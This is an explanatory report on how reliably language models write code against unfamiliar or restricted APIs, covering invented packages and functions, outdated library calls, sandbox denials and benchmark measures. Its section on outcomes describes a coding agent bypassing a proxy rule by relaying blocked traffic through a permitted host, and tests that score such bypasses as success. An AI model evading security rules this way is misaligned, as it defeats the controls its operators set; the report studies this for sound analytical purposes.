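# How reliably language models write code against unfamiliar restricted APIs and language subsets

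## What makes a programming target unfamiliar or restricted?

A programming target is the programming language, the libraries the code calls, and the machine and network it will run on. A target is unfamiliar to a language model when the model's training data contained little or no code for it. It is restricted when someone has removed or forbidden part of what the language or machine would normally allow, usually for security. A target can have one property or both. A new graphics library may be unfamiliar but permit everything, an ordinary Linux server with most of its network access blocked is familiar but restricted, and a company's own cut-down scripting language is both unfamiliar and restricted.

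Unfamiliar and restricted targets both occur in ordinary software work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) lists internal languages built for one kind of task, proprietary configuration files, generated interfaces and local tool conventions, all of which are absent from public code or differ from it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations restrict AI agents with the same controls as any other software: credentials that open only some systems, limits on outgoing traffic, read-only files and no administrator account.

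### How a model produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Nothing in that loop checks whether a function exists. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the example `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, which calls a function that doesn't exist in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. The line is plausible because `np` is the usual short name for NumPy and linear regression is a common numerical task.

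The probabilities depend on the training data, whose patterns are stored in the model's weights during training, and on the prompt. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python selected from 54 million public repositories (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). The prompt is all the text given to the model at that moment, including instructions, documentation, open files and earlier error messages. Its maximum length is called the context window.

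Libraries keep changing after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a library no longer matches what the model learned. In one of their cases, the developers of SciPy, a scientific library, removed the function `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and pointed users to `numpy.histogram`. A model with an earlier cutoff has patterns in its weights that favour the old name, while an update note in its prompt favours the new one. Both affect the next token, so the model may still write the old name despite the note.

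### The software around the model

A library is a collection of ready-made code. A program uses it through its API (application programming interface), which is the library's set of available functions, with their names, arguments and results. Online services also have APIs. A restricted API exposes only the operations that a program has permission to perform. For example, a weather script might get one function that fetches a forecast and none that open files. An API hallucination is code that uses a function, argument or package that does not exist, or uses a real one in an unsupported way. Gao and colleagues use the broader term "code hallucination", which also covers a program that sorts with a different method from the one the user requested.

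A compiler translates a whole program into a form that a machine can run, and rejects programs that break the language's rules. An interpreter executes the program directly, but most interpreters, including CPython, the standard Python interpreter, parse the whole file before running any of it, so they catch syntax errors early. A type checker examines code without running it and flags values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function takes a number. A diagnostic is the error message that a compiler or interpreter returns when it rejects a program. A repair loop sends diagnostics or failed tests back to the model and asks for a corrected program, up to a set number of rounds.

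NIST's *Sandbox* glossary entry defines a sandbox as a controlled environment that limits an untrusted application to essential permissions, usually without access to files or the network. Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in one because generated code is often wrong and public code can be malicious.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. The model only writes text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to act on that text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. A harness may also include a permission layer, which decides whether a command may run, and a sandbox, which limits what a running command can reach, so a refusal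 can come from either.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Davidovich and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, without restrictions. It succeeded in 71.9% of trials in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and it is risky to attribute it to the model alone.

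### What pass@1 counts

Researchers usually judge generated code by running it against unit tests, small programs that compare its results with the expected ones. Chen and colleagues made a standard measure out of this. For each problem they generate *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen programs is correct, and the benchmark score is its average over all problems. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. So pass@1 is the share of tasks that the first program solves.

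In 2021 Codex solved 28.8% of its developers' 164 problems with one program per problem (pass@1), and 70.2% with 100 tries at each. These scores don't describe current models, but the gap between them illustrates that a model may still be able to produce a correct program without producing it first. An agent's pass@1 is a much more forgiving measure than the pass@1 of a single completion, because one trial can contain dozens of failed runs that the agent corrected before submitting its answer. An agent can also have a high pass@1 without being consistent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

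### Missing knowledge, misleading habits and refused actions

Code for an unfamiliar or restricted target can fail for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The model may lack knowledge. Suppose a company has a private Python library, `ledger`, in which the function that lists invoices has the name `open_items`. A model without that information will write a name that would be normal elsewhere:

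```
ledger.get_invoices(2026)
AttributeError: module 'ledger' has no attribute 'get_invoices'
```

Whole languages can pose the same problem. Low-resource languages, such as Racket and Julia, have little public code and therefore little training data, and no-resource languages have almost none. Putting documentation in the prompt may not be enough to solve this. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes models that misuse a private library's real functions or call invented ones even when they have its documentation. The title of *To See is Not to Master* (2026) refers to the same gap between reading an API and using it correctly.

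Habit is a different problem, because here the model has plenty of relevant training and the training points the wrong way. It arises most clearly with a language subset, a version of a known language with some features removed or forbidden. Starlark, the configuration language of the build tool Bazel, has a syntax modelled on Python's. According to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, it has no `class`, `import`, `while` or `try`. A Starlark file looks like Python, so the tokens that would come next in Python remain likely. Monty, an interpreter that the company Pydantic built to run model-written code in a subset of Python, does accept simple classes. It lacks `super()`, the usual way for a class to call the class it inherits from, and Pydantic's *Classes*, a page of Monty's documentation, gives the result:

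```
super().__init__()
NameError: name 'super' is not defined
```

That line is correct inside a class in ordinary Python, so more training on Python would only strengthen the habit of writing it. The model needs to be told how the target differs from ordinary Python, either directly or through an error message that explains the difference.

In the remaining case the code is right and the language is an everyday one, but a security rule blocks the action. A denial is one operation that an enforced security rule refuses. In the set-up of Davidovich and colleagues, all traffic passes through a proxy that permits 205 domains. CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, is not among them:

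```
curl https://cran.r-project.org/
HTTP 403
```

No rewording of the command will help. The agent needs permission, or another source for the packages.

Real failures do not always fit a single category. The SciPy example above involves both missing knowledge of the removal and a habit of using the old name. A restriction can also look like a missing package. Monty allows imports only from a fixed set of bundled modules, and Pydantic's *Python language / parser* states that importing anything else raises `ModuleNotFoundError`. CPython raises the same error when a package isn't installed, and the usual fix is to install it. An agent that tries this in Monty's sandbox will waste its effort.

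### Where a limit shows itself

Documentation is the earliest and most informative place for a model to learn what is restricted. A written list can cover every forbidden feature before the model writes any code, and it can also give replacements. Bazel's documentation, for example, tells readers to use `load` instead of `import` and `==` instead of `is`. Such a list helps only if it is in the prompt or the agent opens it, and often there isn't one. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not tell their agents the rules.

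Some restrictions are enforced at compile time, when the interpreter or compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. Monty, for example, rejects `del cache["old"]` with a `NotImplementedError` that begins "The monty syntax parser does not yet support". From this message a model can learn that the construct is unavailable rather than mistyped. Because nothing has run, the rejected program also has no side effects. Curiosity's *The language subset*, which documents a product that uses a port of Monty's subset, gives this as the reason to prefer early rejection when a model wrote the code. If a script sends three of ten emails before it hits a forbidden line, no corrected version can unsend them. A harness can also add its own check. *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent for spatial reasoning, returns an error that names the forbidden module, builtin or pattern so that the model can revise its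 code.

Run-time errors appear only when a line executes, so tests miss a forbidden call in a branch they never reach. The error messages also vary a lot in usefulness, even within one interpreter. A misspelt variable would produce the same message as the `super` example above, so a model has to guess whether the name is misspelt or the feature is unsupported. But when code tries to subclass Python's integer type, Monty's error message states that it "does not support subclassing 'int'" and lists the classes that are allowed. A model could plausibly fix that in one round without documentation.

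The least informative limit is a bare operating-system or network error. Under the policies of Davidovich and colleagues, a write to a protected folder fails with EROFS (read-only file system), an attempt to change firewall rules fails with EPERM (operation not permitted), and a connection that skips the proxy is refused. Each error shows only that one operation failed. A refused connection looks the same whether a firewall rejected it or the server is down, so the agent cannot tell from the message whether to retry, or even whether a rule exists. It can find out more only by trying other things. Designers can avoid this by returning a description of the denied access, as *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, does when an agent makes a forbidden API call.

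Some differences produce no error or warning. In Python, a class can define its own length, and an object of that class counts as false in a condition when its length is zero. Monty ignores that definition and treats every such object as true, so code under `if basket:` runs even when the basket is empty, and only a test would reveal the problem.

### What can happen next

To see the possible outcomes, suppose an agent has to fit a statistical model in R. The usual instructions involve downloading packages from CRAN, but the proxy blocks CRAN.

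| Outcome | Meaning | In the R task |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The final state passes the task's tests | The analysis runs and the estimates are right |
| Wrong code | The run ends in time, but its result fails the tests | The agent writes its own substitute for the package, with a mistake in it |
| Exhausted budget | Time, tokens or repair rounds run out | The agent is still building substitutes when the clock stops |
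| Repeated denied attempts | The agent tries a refused operation again, unchanged or nearly so | It requests the CRAN address ten times |
| Permitted alternative | The agent takes another route that the security rules allow | It installs the same packages from conda-forge, an archive on the permitted list |
| Bypass | The agent takes a route that defeats the purpose of a rule | It relays traffic from CRAN through a permitted host |
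| Stopping to report | The agent halts and tells the user what the rules refused | It explains that CRAN is blocked and asks for access |

One run can involve several of these. An agent may request CRAN ten times, then switch to conda-forge and succeed. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the record of everything the agent did) from the final state of the environment. Most tests examine only the final state, so a bypass that ends in a working program counts as a success unless someone reads the transcript.

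Whether a workaround is a permitted alternative or a bypass depends on the rule's purpose. Fetching the packages from conda-forge does no harm if CRAN is blocked to keep company data from leaking out, but it may defeat the block if the purpose is to let in only vetted packages, even though the proxy allows it. People can disagree about such cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a simulated flight-booking task. The test counted this as a failure, and an airline might well agree, but Anthropic considered it a better solution for the customer.

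It is hard to tell from run times alone how often agents stop to report a problem. Davidovich and colleagues class a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its allotted time, as an early stop if it ended within the shortest tenth of run times for that task, and otherwise as a wrong solution. An early stop may be a clear report to the user or an agent that gave up. Agents can also be instructed to report. *AC4A* has an "Ask" mode, set in the agent's standing instructions, in which the agent responds to a denial by requesting permission. For some tasks, reporting is the best an agent can do. One of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench requires an agent to count the tokens in a particular dataset, which is impossible within the rules when the dataset's host is not on the permitted list.

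## How often do models call packages and functions that do not exist?

### Four kinds of API hallucination

An API hallucination can be an invented package, an invented function, an invented argument or the misuse of a real call. A package is a unit of code that developers download from a public registry. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, prints a line of JavaScript by Claude Haiku 4.5 that loads an invented package:

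```
const { NodeSDK } = require('@opentelemetry/auto');
Error: Cannot find module '@opentelemetry/auto'
```

In the NumPy example from Gao and colleagues, the package is real and the function is invented:

```
np.linear_regression(X, y)
AttributeError: module 'numpy' has no attribute 'linear_regression'
```

A variant of this error is calling a real method on the wrong kind of object. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a checker for code that replaces outdated calls, classes this as a "misplaced member". An example is calling `append`, a method of Python lists, on a NumPy array, which has no such method.

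For an invented argument, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, give a call to `CountVectorizer`, which counts words in texts and belongs to the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its `stop_words` argument is real and `punctuation_pattern` is not:

```
CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')
TypeError: CountVectorizer.__init__() got an unexpected keyword argument 'punctuation_pattern'
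```

Misuse of a real call is harder to spot, because every name in it is correct. NumPy's `random.choice` picks items from a one-dimensional list, and it rejects a list of coordinate pairs:

```
np.random.choice([(3, 3), (3, 4)])
ValueError: a must be 1-dimensional
```

Invented names can be hard to distinguish from outdated ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also count `use_line_collection`, an argument to a function in the plotting library Matplotlib, as imaginary. Earlier versions of Matplotlib accepted it, so the model may have learned it from code that was correct at the time.

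### Why models make up names

Language models don't look up names during ordinary text generation, so they can give a high probability to a name made of familiar parts even if no package has that name. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote `@opentelemetry/auto`, which joins a real prefix to the first word of a real package, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. It loaded the real package correctly in the next line.

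Training does little to stop models from calling packages and functions that do not exist. Gao and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, gives no explicit signal about which tokens the model must not produce. For example, a model can train on thousands of correct NumPy calls without being shown which functions NumPy lacks.

Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to packages by informal names, and the companies train on much the same public text. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, programs written with Ember, a web framework, import code from `@ember/service`, but that module ships inside Ember's main package, so there is no separate `@ember/service` package to install. Both explanations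 are plausible, but Churilov did not test them.

Many invented package names recur when a model is given the same prompt again. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 models and reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented packages came back in all ten runs. Switching to a larger model in the same family may not help much. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B produced clean code for only 14 of the 85 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B had failed.

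It is possible to add the missing lookup. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, monitors package names while the model is still generating them.

### Invented packages in 2026

Churilov repeated the 2024 experiment on five newer models in April 2026 and published corrected results that November. Each model answered the same 39,969 programming questions, half asking for Python and half for JavaScript. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. Five responses are missing from the stored data, which leaves 199,840. A script extracted package names from the install commands and import statements.

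In November, Churilov looked these names up in the live registries, using two independent methods in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups agreed that it was. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with when the model generated the name, so a name registered afterwards still counted as invented.

The rate per mention is the percentage of all package references that were invented. The rate per generation is the percentage of responses with at least one invented reference.

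| Model | Per mention | Per mention, Python | Per mention, JavaScript | Per generation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

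GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate of invented packages per mention but the best rate per generation. This is mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an empty response can't contain an invented package. Excluding those responses, about 3.1% of its generations contained an invented package, more than for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2.

Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript. Churilov tentatively suggests that this is because Python package names follow a wider mix of conventions, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible but wrong name. Models also invented packages more often when answering the questions written by a language model (about 5% of package mentions) than when answering those from Stack Overflow (2% to 3%).

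All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. Of the 104, 54 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package.

The new rates are about a fifth lower than the 4.6% to 6.1% in earlier versions of the same paper, mostly because those versions treated import names as package names and so counted some correct code as hallucination. A Python package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. For example, developers install the image-processing library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. The November version excludes a name that appears only in import statements if it is known to belong to a real package. It still counts a wrong name in an install command, because `pip install` fetches whatever package has exactly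 that name. These and other corrections also shortened the list of names that all five models invented, which previously had 127 entries.

The best models have hardly improved since 2024. In that year's experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, which covered 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented 5.2% of packages on average and open-source models 21.7%. The lowest rate was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 3.63% in 2026. Open models have changed more. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is only one model, and Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024. The comparison between years is rough because the 2024 names did not go through the same checks against live registries.

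The 2026 experiment's rates could be biased in either direction. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. But the table that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 names, so some correct imports probably still count as errors. The models also answered in a single response, without a registry to search or an interpreter to run the code, while a coding agent usually has both. All five models tested are older than the leading models of December 2026.

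### What a few percent means for a project

Suppose a model writes each file of a project in a separate response, and each response has the same independent probability *r* of containing an invented package. The probability that at least one of *n* files contains one is

1 − (1 − r)^n

At the lowest of Churilov's rates per generation (2.15%), the chance that at least one of 100 files is affected comes to 89%, and at the highest (3.39%) it comes to 97%. On average, two or three of the 100 files would be affected. A project of the same size would have four to six such files if it were written only in Python, and about one if it were written only in JavaScript.

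This calculation is too pessimistic for most real projects. Each question in the experiment was a new task, whereas the files in a project tend to share a few packages that the developer has already installed. Still, an error rate that looks small for one response makes at least one error likely in a large body of code, so a person or a tool has to check every new dependency. Most of these errors are easy to find because installing or importing a package that does not exist fails at once, but the errors where the installation succeeds cause more trouble.

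### When the wrong name exists

In August 2026, Raj and Sahu tried to catch both nonexistent and suspicious packages, using models small enough for developers to run themselves. Their detector first looks a name up on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier labels it as suspicious or not based on its name and metadata, mainly the number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. Over 385 runs of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the detector gave 823 verdicts on packages, 179 of which (21.7%) were flags. The package was missing from PyPI in 89 of the flagged cases and existed in the other 90, which a simple lookup would have let through.

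Many of those 90 may be correct code, although Raj and Sahu describe them as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The detector reads names from import statements, and 36 of the 90 flags are for `pil`. `import PIL` is the normal way to load Pillow, a widely used image library. The detector has a table that translates import names into package names, but it uses the table only when PyPI has no package under the import name, and PyPI has a separate package called `pil`. The same doubt applies to `faiss`, `tabula`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also import names of real libraries. Together with `pil`, they account for 52 of the 90 flags.

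Whether such a name is a mistake depends on the line it appears in. `import tabula` is correct in a program that uses `tabula-py`, a package for extracting tables from PDF files. But Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that `pip install tabula` installs an unrelated formatter for text tables, last released in November 2012. A registry lookup can therefore accept the wrong package or reject a correct import.

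Modules that come with the language also cause false alarms. Python's `json` and `math`, for example, need no installation and appear in no registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that counting such modules as invented raised the Python hallucination rates by up to 7.6 percentage points under default settings. Churilov checked for this error and found no built-in modules among the names in the earlier versions.

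Hallucination rates also depend on the prompts. Of Raj and Sahu's 300 prompts, 105 were adversarial. Some named made-up packages, and others were worded to lead the model to invent one. After one retry, Llama 3.1 8B's output still contained a flagged package for 73% of the prompts in the hardest category, but for none of the 20 data-engineering prompts. Djire and colleagues found that planting invented package names in the prompt raised hallucination rates by up to 45 percentage points. Raj and Sahu's 21.7% therefore can't be compared with Churilov's 3.6% to 5.0%, and it doesn't describe ordinary use of a small model.

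Package names that models invent repeatedly also create a security risk. An attacker can register one and fill the package with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting, and anyone who then follows the model's install command will run that code. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1.1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so not every registration is an attack. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

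### Invented functions and web requests

Models invent functions and arguments at higher rates than packages, but the evidence is older and less reliable. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used library features that do not exist. The count relies on four types of Python error, which can also have other causes. The researchers inspected 600 of these failures by hand and, in two of the three task sets, traced over a third to unclear prompts. For instance, a prompt might ask for a "dataset" without specifying which data structure the tests would supply.

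Newer models may choose the wrong real function more often than they invent one. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests knowledge of functions that exist only in particular versions of a library. In most of their function-level errors, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B chose a valid function that did not fit the task. Invention can still be the more common error when a function is too new for the model to have learned it. Ashik and colleagues gave models documentation for newly added functions, and in 63% of the cases where a model failed to use the new function, it invented one instead.

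Calls to web APIs are harder than calls to a library, because there is more to remember. The program sends a request over HTTP, the protocol of the web, to an endpoint, which is the combination of a URL and a method such as GET (usually for reading data) or POST (often for creating it). The arguments can go in the URL, the headers or the body of the request. To create a calendar with Google's API, for example, a program sends:

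```
axios.post(server + '/calendar/v3/calendars', {
  summary: 'Example Calendar',
  timeZone: 'America/Los_Angeles'
});
```

`axios` is a JavaScript library for sending requests, and `server` stands for Google's address. The calendar's name goes in an argument called `summary`, which would be hard to guess.

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 395 such tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. It covers 21 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all tested in September 2025 without documentation. The test software intercepted each request before it left the machine and compared it with the correct request and the API's official specification.

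The best open model, Code Llama 70B, got 30% of the requests right, and GPT-4o got 60%. Among the open models that produced working code, 14% to 39% of the URLs were not in the specification. In a second test, the researchers supplied the right endpoint and the models had to write only the arguments. Code Llama 70B then got 40% right and GPT-4o 77%, but 6% to 31% of the open models' arguments were still invalid for the endpoint. The Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models scored zero on the full requests because they did not continue the starter code in a valid way, so their scores have little to do with knowledge of the APIs.

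In July 2026 the same team tested two remedies on a similar set of older open models (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*). Without either remedy, the models that produced working code invented 31% of endpoints on average. The rate was similar, at 29%, on 28 new tasks taken from real GitHub projects, even though the models solved far more of those tasks.

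One remedy was to search the specification for the five endpoints most likely to be relevant and put their documentation in the prompt. This cut invented endpoints by 82% on the original tasks, but by only 10% on the GitHub tasks. Models then also tended to use optional arguments, such as Asana's `opt_pretty`, simply because the documentation listed them. `opt_pretty` formats a response for human readers and is meant for debugging.

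The other remedy, constrained decoding, checks the model's output against the API specification during generation. Software translates the specification into patterns that describe every permitted request. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the pattern to zero. Invented endpoints and arguments fell to zero for every model because the method rules them out. The method needs a machine-readable specification and control over the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o.

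Constrained decoding also raised the average share of correct requests on the original tasks from 13% to 28%. The other 72% contained no invented endpoints or arguments, but some did not run, and others were valid requests that did not do what the task asked.

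## Can models use a library that changed after training or that they have never seen?

Constrained decoding forces a model to stay within an API's specification. Most developers use a weaker method, putting the current documentation in the prompt and expecting the model to follow it. Documentation helps a lot, but models still make mistakes with it, whether they were trained on an older version of the library or have never seen it.

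### Old patterns in the weights, new ones in the prompt

In cases like that of `scipy.histogram`, a model's training leads it towards an old function and its prompt leads it towards a new one. Ashik and colleagues call this a context-memory conflict. Their experiment, published in April 2026, covers 270 changes made after December 2023 to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas. In 45 cases the developers removed a function, or deprecated it (warned users to stop relying on it), and named a replacement. In 128 they changed a function's name, arguments or return type, and in 97 they added a function. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models, GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, all with training data that ends before the changes.

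Each model had to write a short program demonstrating each change. One prompt contained only a brief note about the change. Another added the function's documentation, including its arguments and any code examples. A program counted as adopting the change if it contained any attempt to use it, even with the wrong arguments. GPT-5 mini judged adoption and agreed with human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. The execution rate is the percentage of adopting programs that ran without an error in the library version that introduced the change.

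| Type of change | Adoption, note only (%) | Adoption, with documentation (%) | Execution, note only (%) | Execution, with documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal or deprecation | 59 | 95 | 46 | 77 |
| Modification | 77 | 87 | 44 | 58 |
| Addition | 88 | 97 | 38 | 64 |
| Average | 75 | 93 | 43 | 66 |

Combining the two rates gives the share of programs that both adopted the change and ran, which was about 34% of all 2,970 when the prompt had only the note and about 58% when it also had the documentation. These figures are upper limits on the success rate, because nobody checked whether the programs that ran gave the right output.

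With documentation, models did best on removed functions, probably because many of the replacements existed before December 2023. Modified functions were the hardest because they often keep their name and most of their arguments, so the familiar call still looks right.

### Ignored updates and wrong arguments

Ashik and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, and then to check their code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary. This raised the average execution rate from 66% to 74%, mostly because of the check. The models found these errors by rereading, without running anything.

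With this best prompt, which included full documentation and instructions to check the work, 195 programs still did not adopt the change. Of these failures, 42.1% ignored what the update required, 16.4% used only the old API, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Most of the rest had little to do with the update or called invented functions. Programs that used only the old API were rare, at about 1% of all programs.

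Of the 195 failures, 173 involved modified functions, most often because the model called the right function but ignored the change to its arguments. Another 19 involved new functions. The model invented a function in 12 of these and ignored the new one in the other 7, so the 63% invention rate comes from a very small sample. Only three failures involved a removed or deprecated function, and in two of those the model used both the old function and its replacement.

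One of those seven involved `unique_values`, which NumPy added in June 2024 to return the distinct elements of an array. GPT-4o mini had the documentation and the instruction to check its work, but wrote:

```
array = np.array([1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5])
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model called `np.unique`, an older function, and used the new name only for a variable. The second line should have been `unique_values = np.unique_values(array)`. But NumPy still has `np.unique`, so this program runs, gives the right numbers and would pass an ordinary unit test. Ignoring an update does practical harm only if the old function has been removed, soon will be, or now behaves differently.

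Code that calls a deprecated function works only until the developers remove that function, so *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores programs twice, once accepting deprecated calls and once rejecting them. Its best customised model scored 31.7% on the lenient measure and 26.8% on the strict one.

Choosing the right function does not guarantee a correct call. In the experiment by Ashik and colleagues, 781 programs adopted the change but crashed, even with the best prompt. About 27% of these crashes came from wrong arguments and 16% from false assumptions about what the function does or returns. Another 48% had nothing to do with the update, such as syntax errors. In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly chose `cubature`, a new SciPy function for numerical integration:

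```
cubature(f, a=[0], b=[1], args=(np.arange(10),), rule='genz-malek')
```

The function and all the argument names are real, but `rule` accepts only certain values, and the value for this method is `genz-malik`, with an "i". A check of only the function and argument names would miss the mistake.

All 11 models are old, and some are very small. The strongest, GPT-4o mini, adopted 98.6% of changes when it had documentation, and 76.6% of those programs ran. Larger models of that period also had trouble with library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 problems that each required a particular library version, even with ten tries per problem. These results show how the conflict arises, but they are weak evidence of how often it affects the leading models of December 2026.

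### Documentation and examples for uncommon libraries

Models learn less about an uncommon library during training, so they have less to unlearn but also less to build on. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,017 functions from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. These Python libraries are public, but each appears in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with over five million for pandas.

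Every task was a program with one line missing, together with the output that the complete program should produce. For instance, a model might see this code and the expected output `ivy.array([5, 7, 9])`:

```
import ivy
x = ivy.array([1, 2, 3])
y = ivy.array([4, 5, 6])
```

The missing line is `z = ivy.add(x, y)`. On the Ibis tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B found the right line 23% of the time without documentation. That rose to 67% when the prompt included documentation for the top five functions from a keyword search, and to 88% when it included only the correct function's documentation. Sometimes the search missed the correct function, or the model picked a different one of the five. In one Polars task, the model used `ends_with` instead of `starts_with`.

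When the researchers removed the code examples from the documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's accuracy across the four libraries fell from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39. Removing the written descriptions or the lists of arguments made little difference.

Much of the drop came from the search, which relied on the examples to find the right function. Without them, the search ranked the correct function in its top five for at most a third of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right documentation directly, removing the examples lowered accuracy from 0.79–0.90 to 0.56–0.84. The result may also overstate the value of examples because these ones contained the answers. The researchers had made each task by deleting a line from an example that remained in the documentation.

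A fairer test used 133 Ivy functions whose documentation had more than one example, so that the example in the prompt could differ from the task. Documentation still helped every model, but four of the five did better with the example removed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, for instance, rose from 69% to 80%. The exception, a version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 85% with the example and 83% without it.

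The other models often copied details from the example that did not suit the task. In one case the documentation's example used the setting `'VALID'`, but the task needed `'SAME'`. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied `'VALID'`. It answered correctly after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving several varied examples for each function.

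### Private company libraries

Private libraries are harder to study because researchers rarely have access to them. Two 2026 papers, *To See is Not to Master* and *Learning from Execution*, use recent public libraries as stand-ins: ndonnx, for array calculations, and numba-cuda, for running Python on Nvidia graphics chips. Both libraries first appeared in June 2024. The 356 tasks are harder than filling in one line because they require an average of about five functions for ndonnx and seven for numba-cuda.

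The researchers gave the models exactly the function specifications each task needed, which is better than any real search would manage. The table shows pass@1 with and without those specifications. The Llama and DeepSeek results come from *To See is Not to Master*, and the Qwen and GLM results come from *Learning from Execution*.

| Model | ndonnx, without (%) | ndonnx, with (%) | numba-cuda, without (%) | numba-cuda, with (%) |
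|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

No model reached 60%. Scores without specifications are well above zero because models could solve some tasks in ordinary Python and because the numba-cuda tasks contain strong hints.

For three small models using ndonnx, documentation cut the share of library calls to nonexistent functions from 26.3% to 1.6%. But their programs used only 47% of the functions that the tasks required, even though the prompt listed all of them. The main difficulty was now working out which functions to combine and how.

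Some of the remaining errors look like habits from NumPy. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had the specification `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)` in its prompt, but wrote:

```
ndonnx.where(y == 0)
TypeError: where() missing 2 required positional arguments: 'a' and 'b'
```

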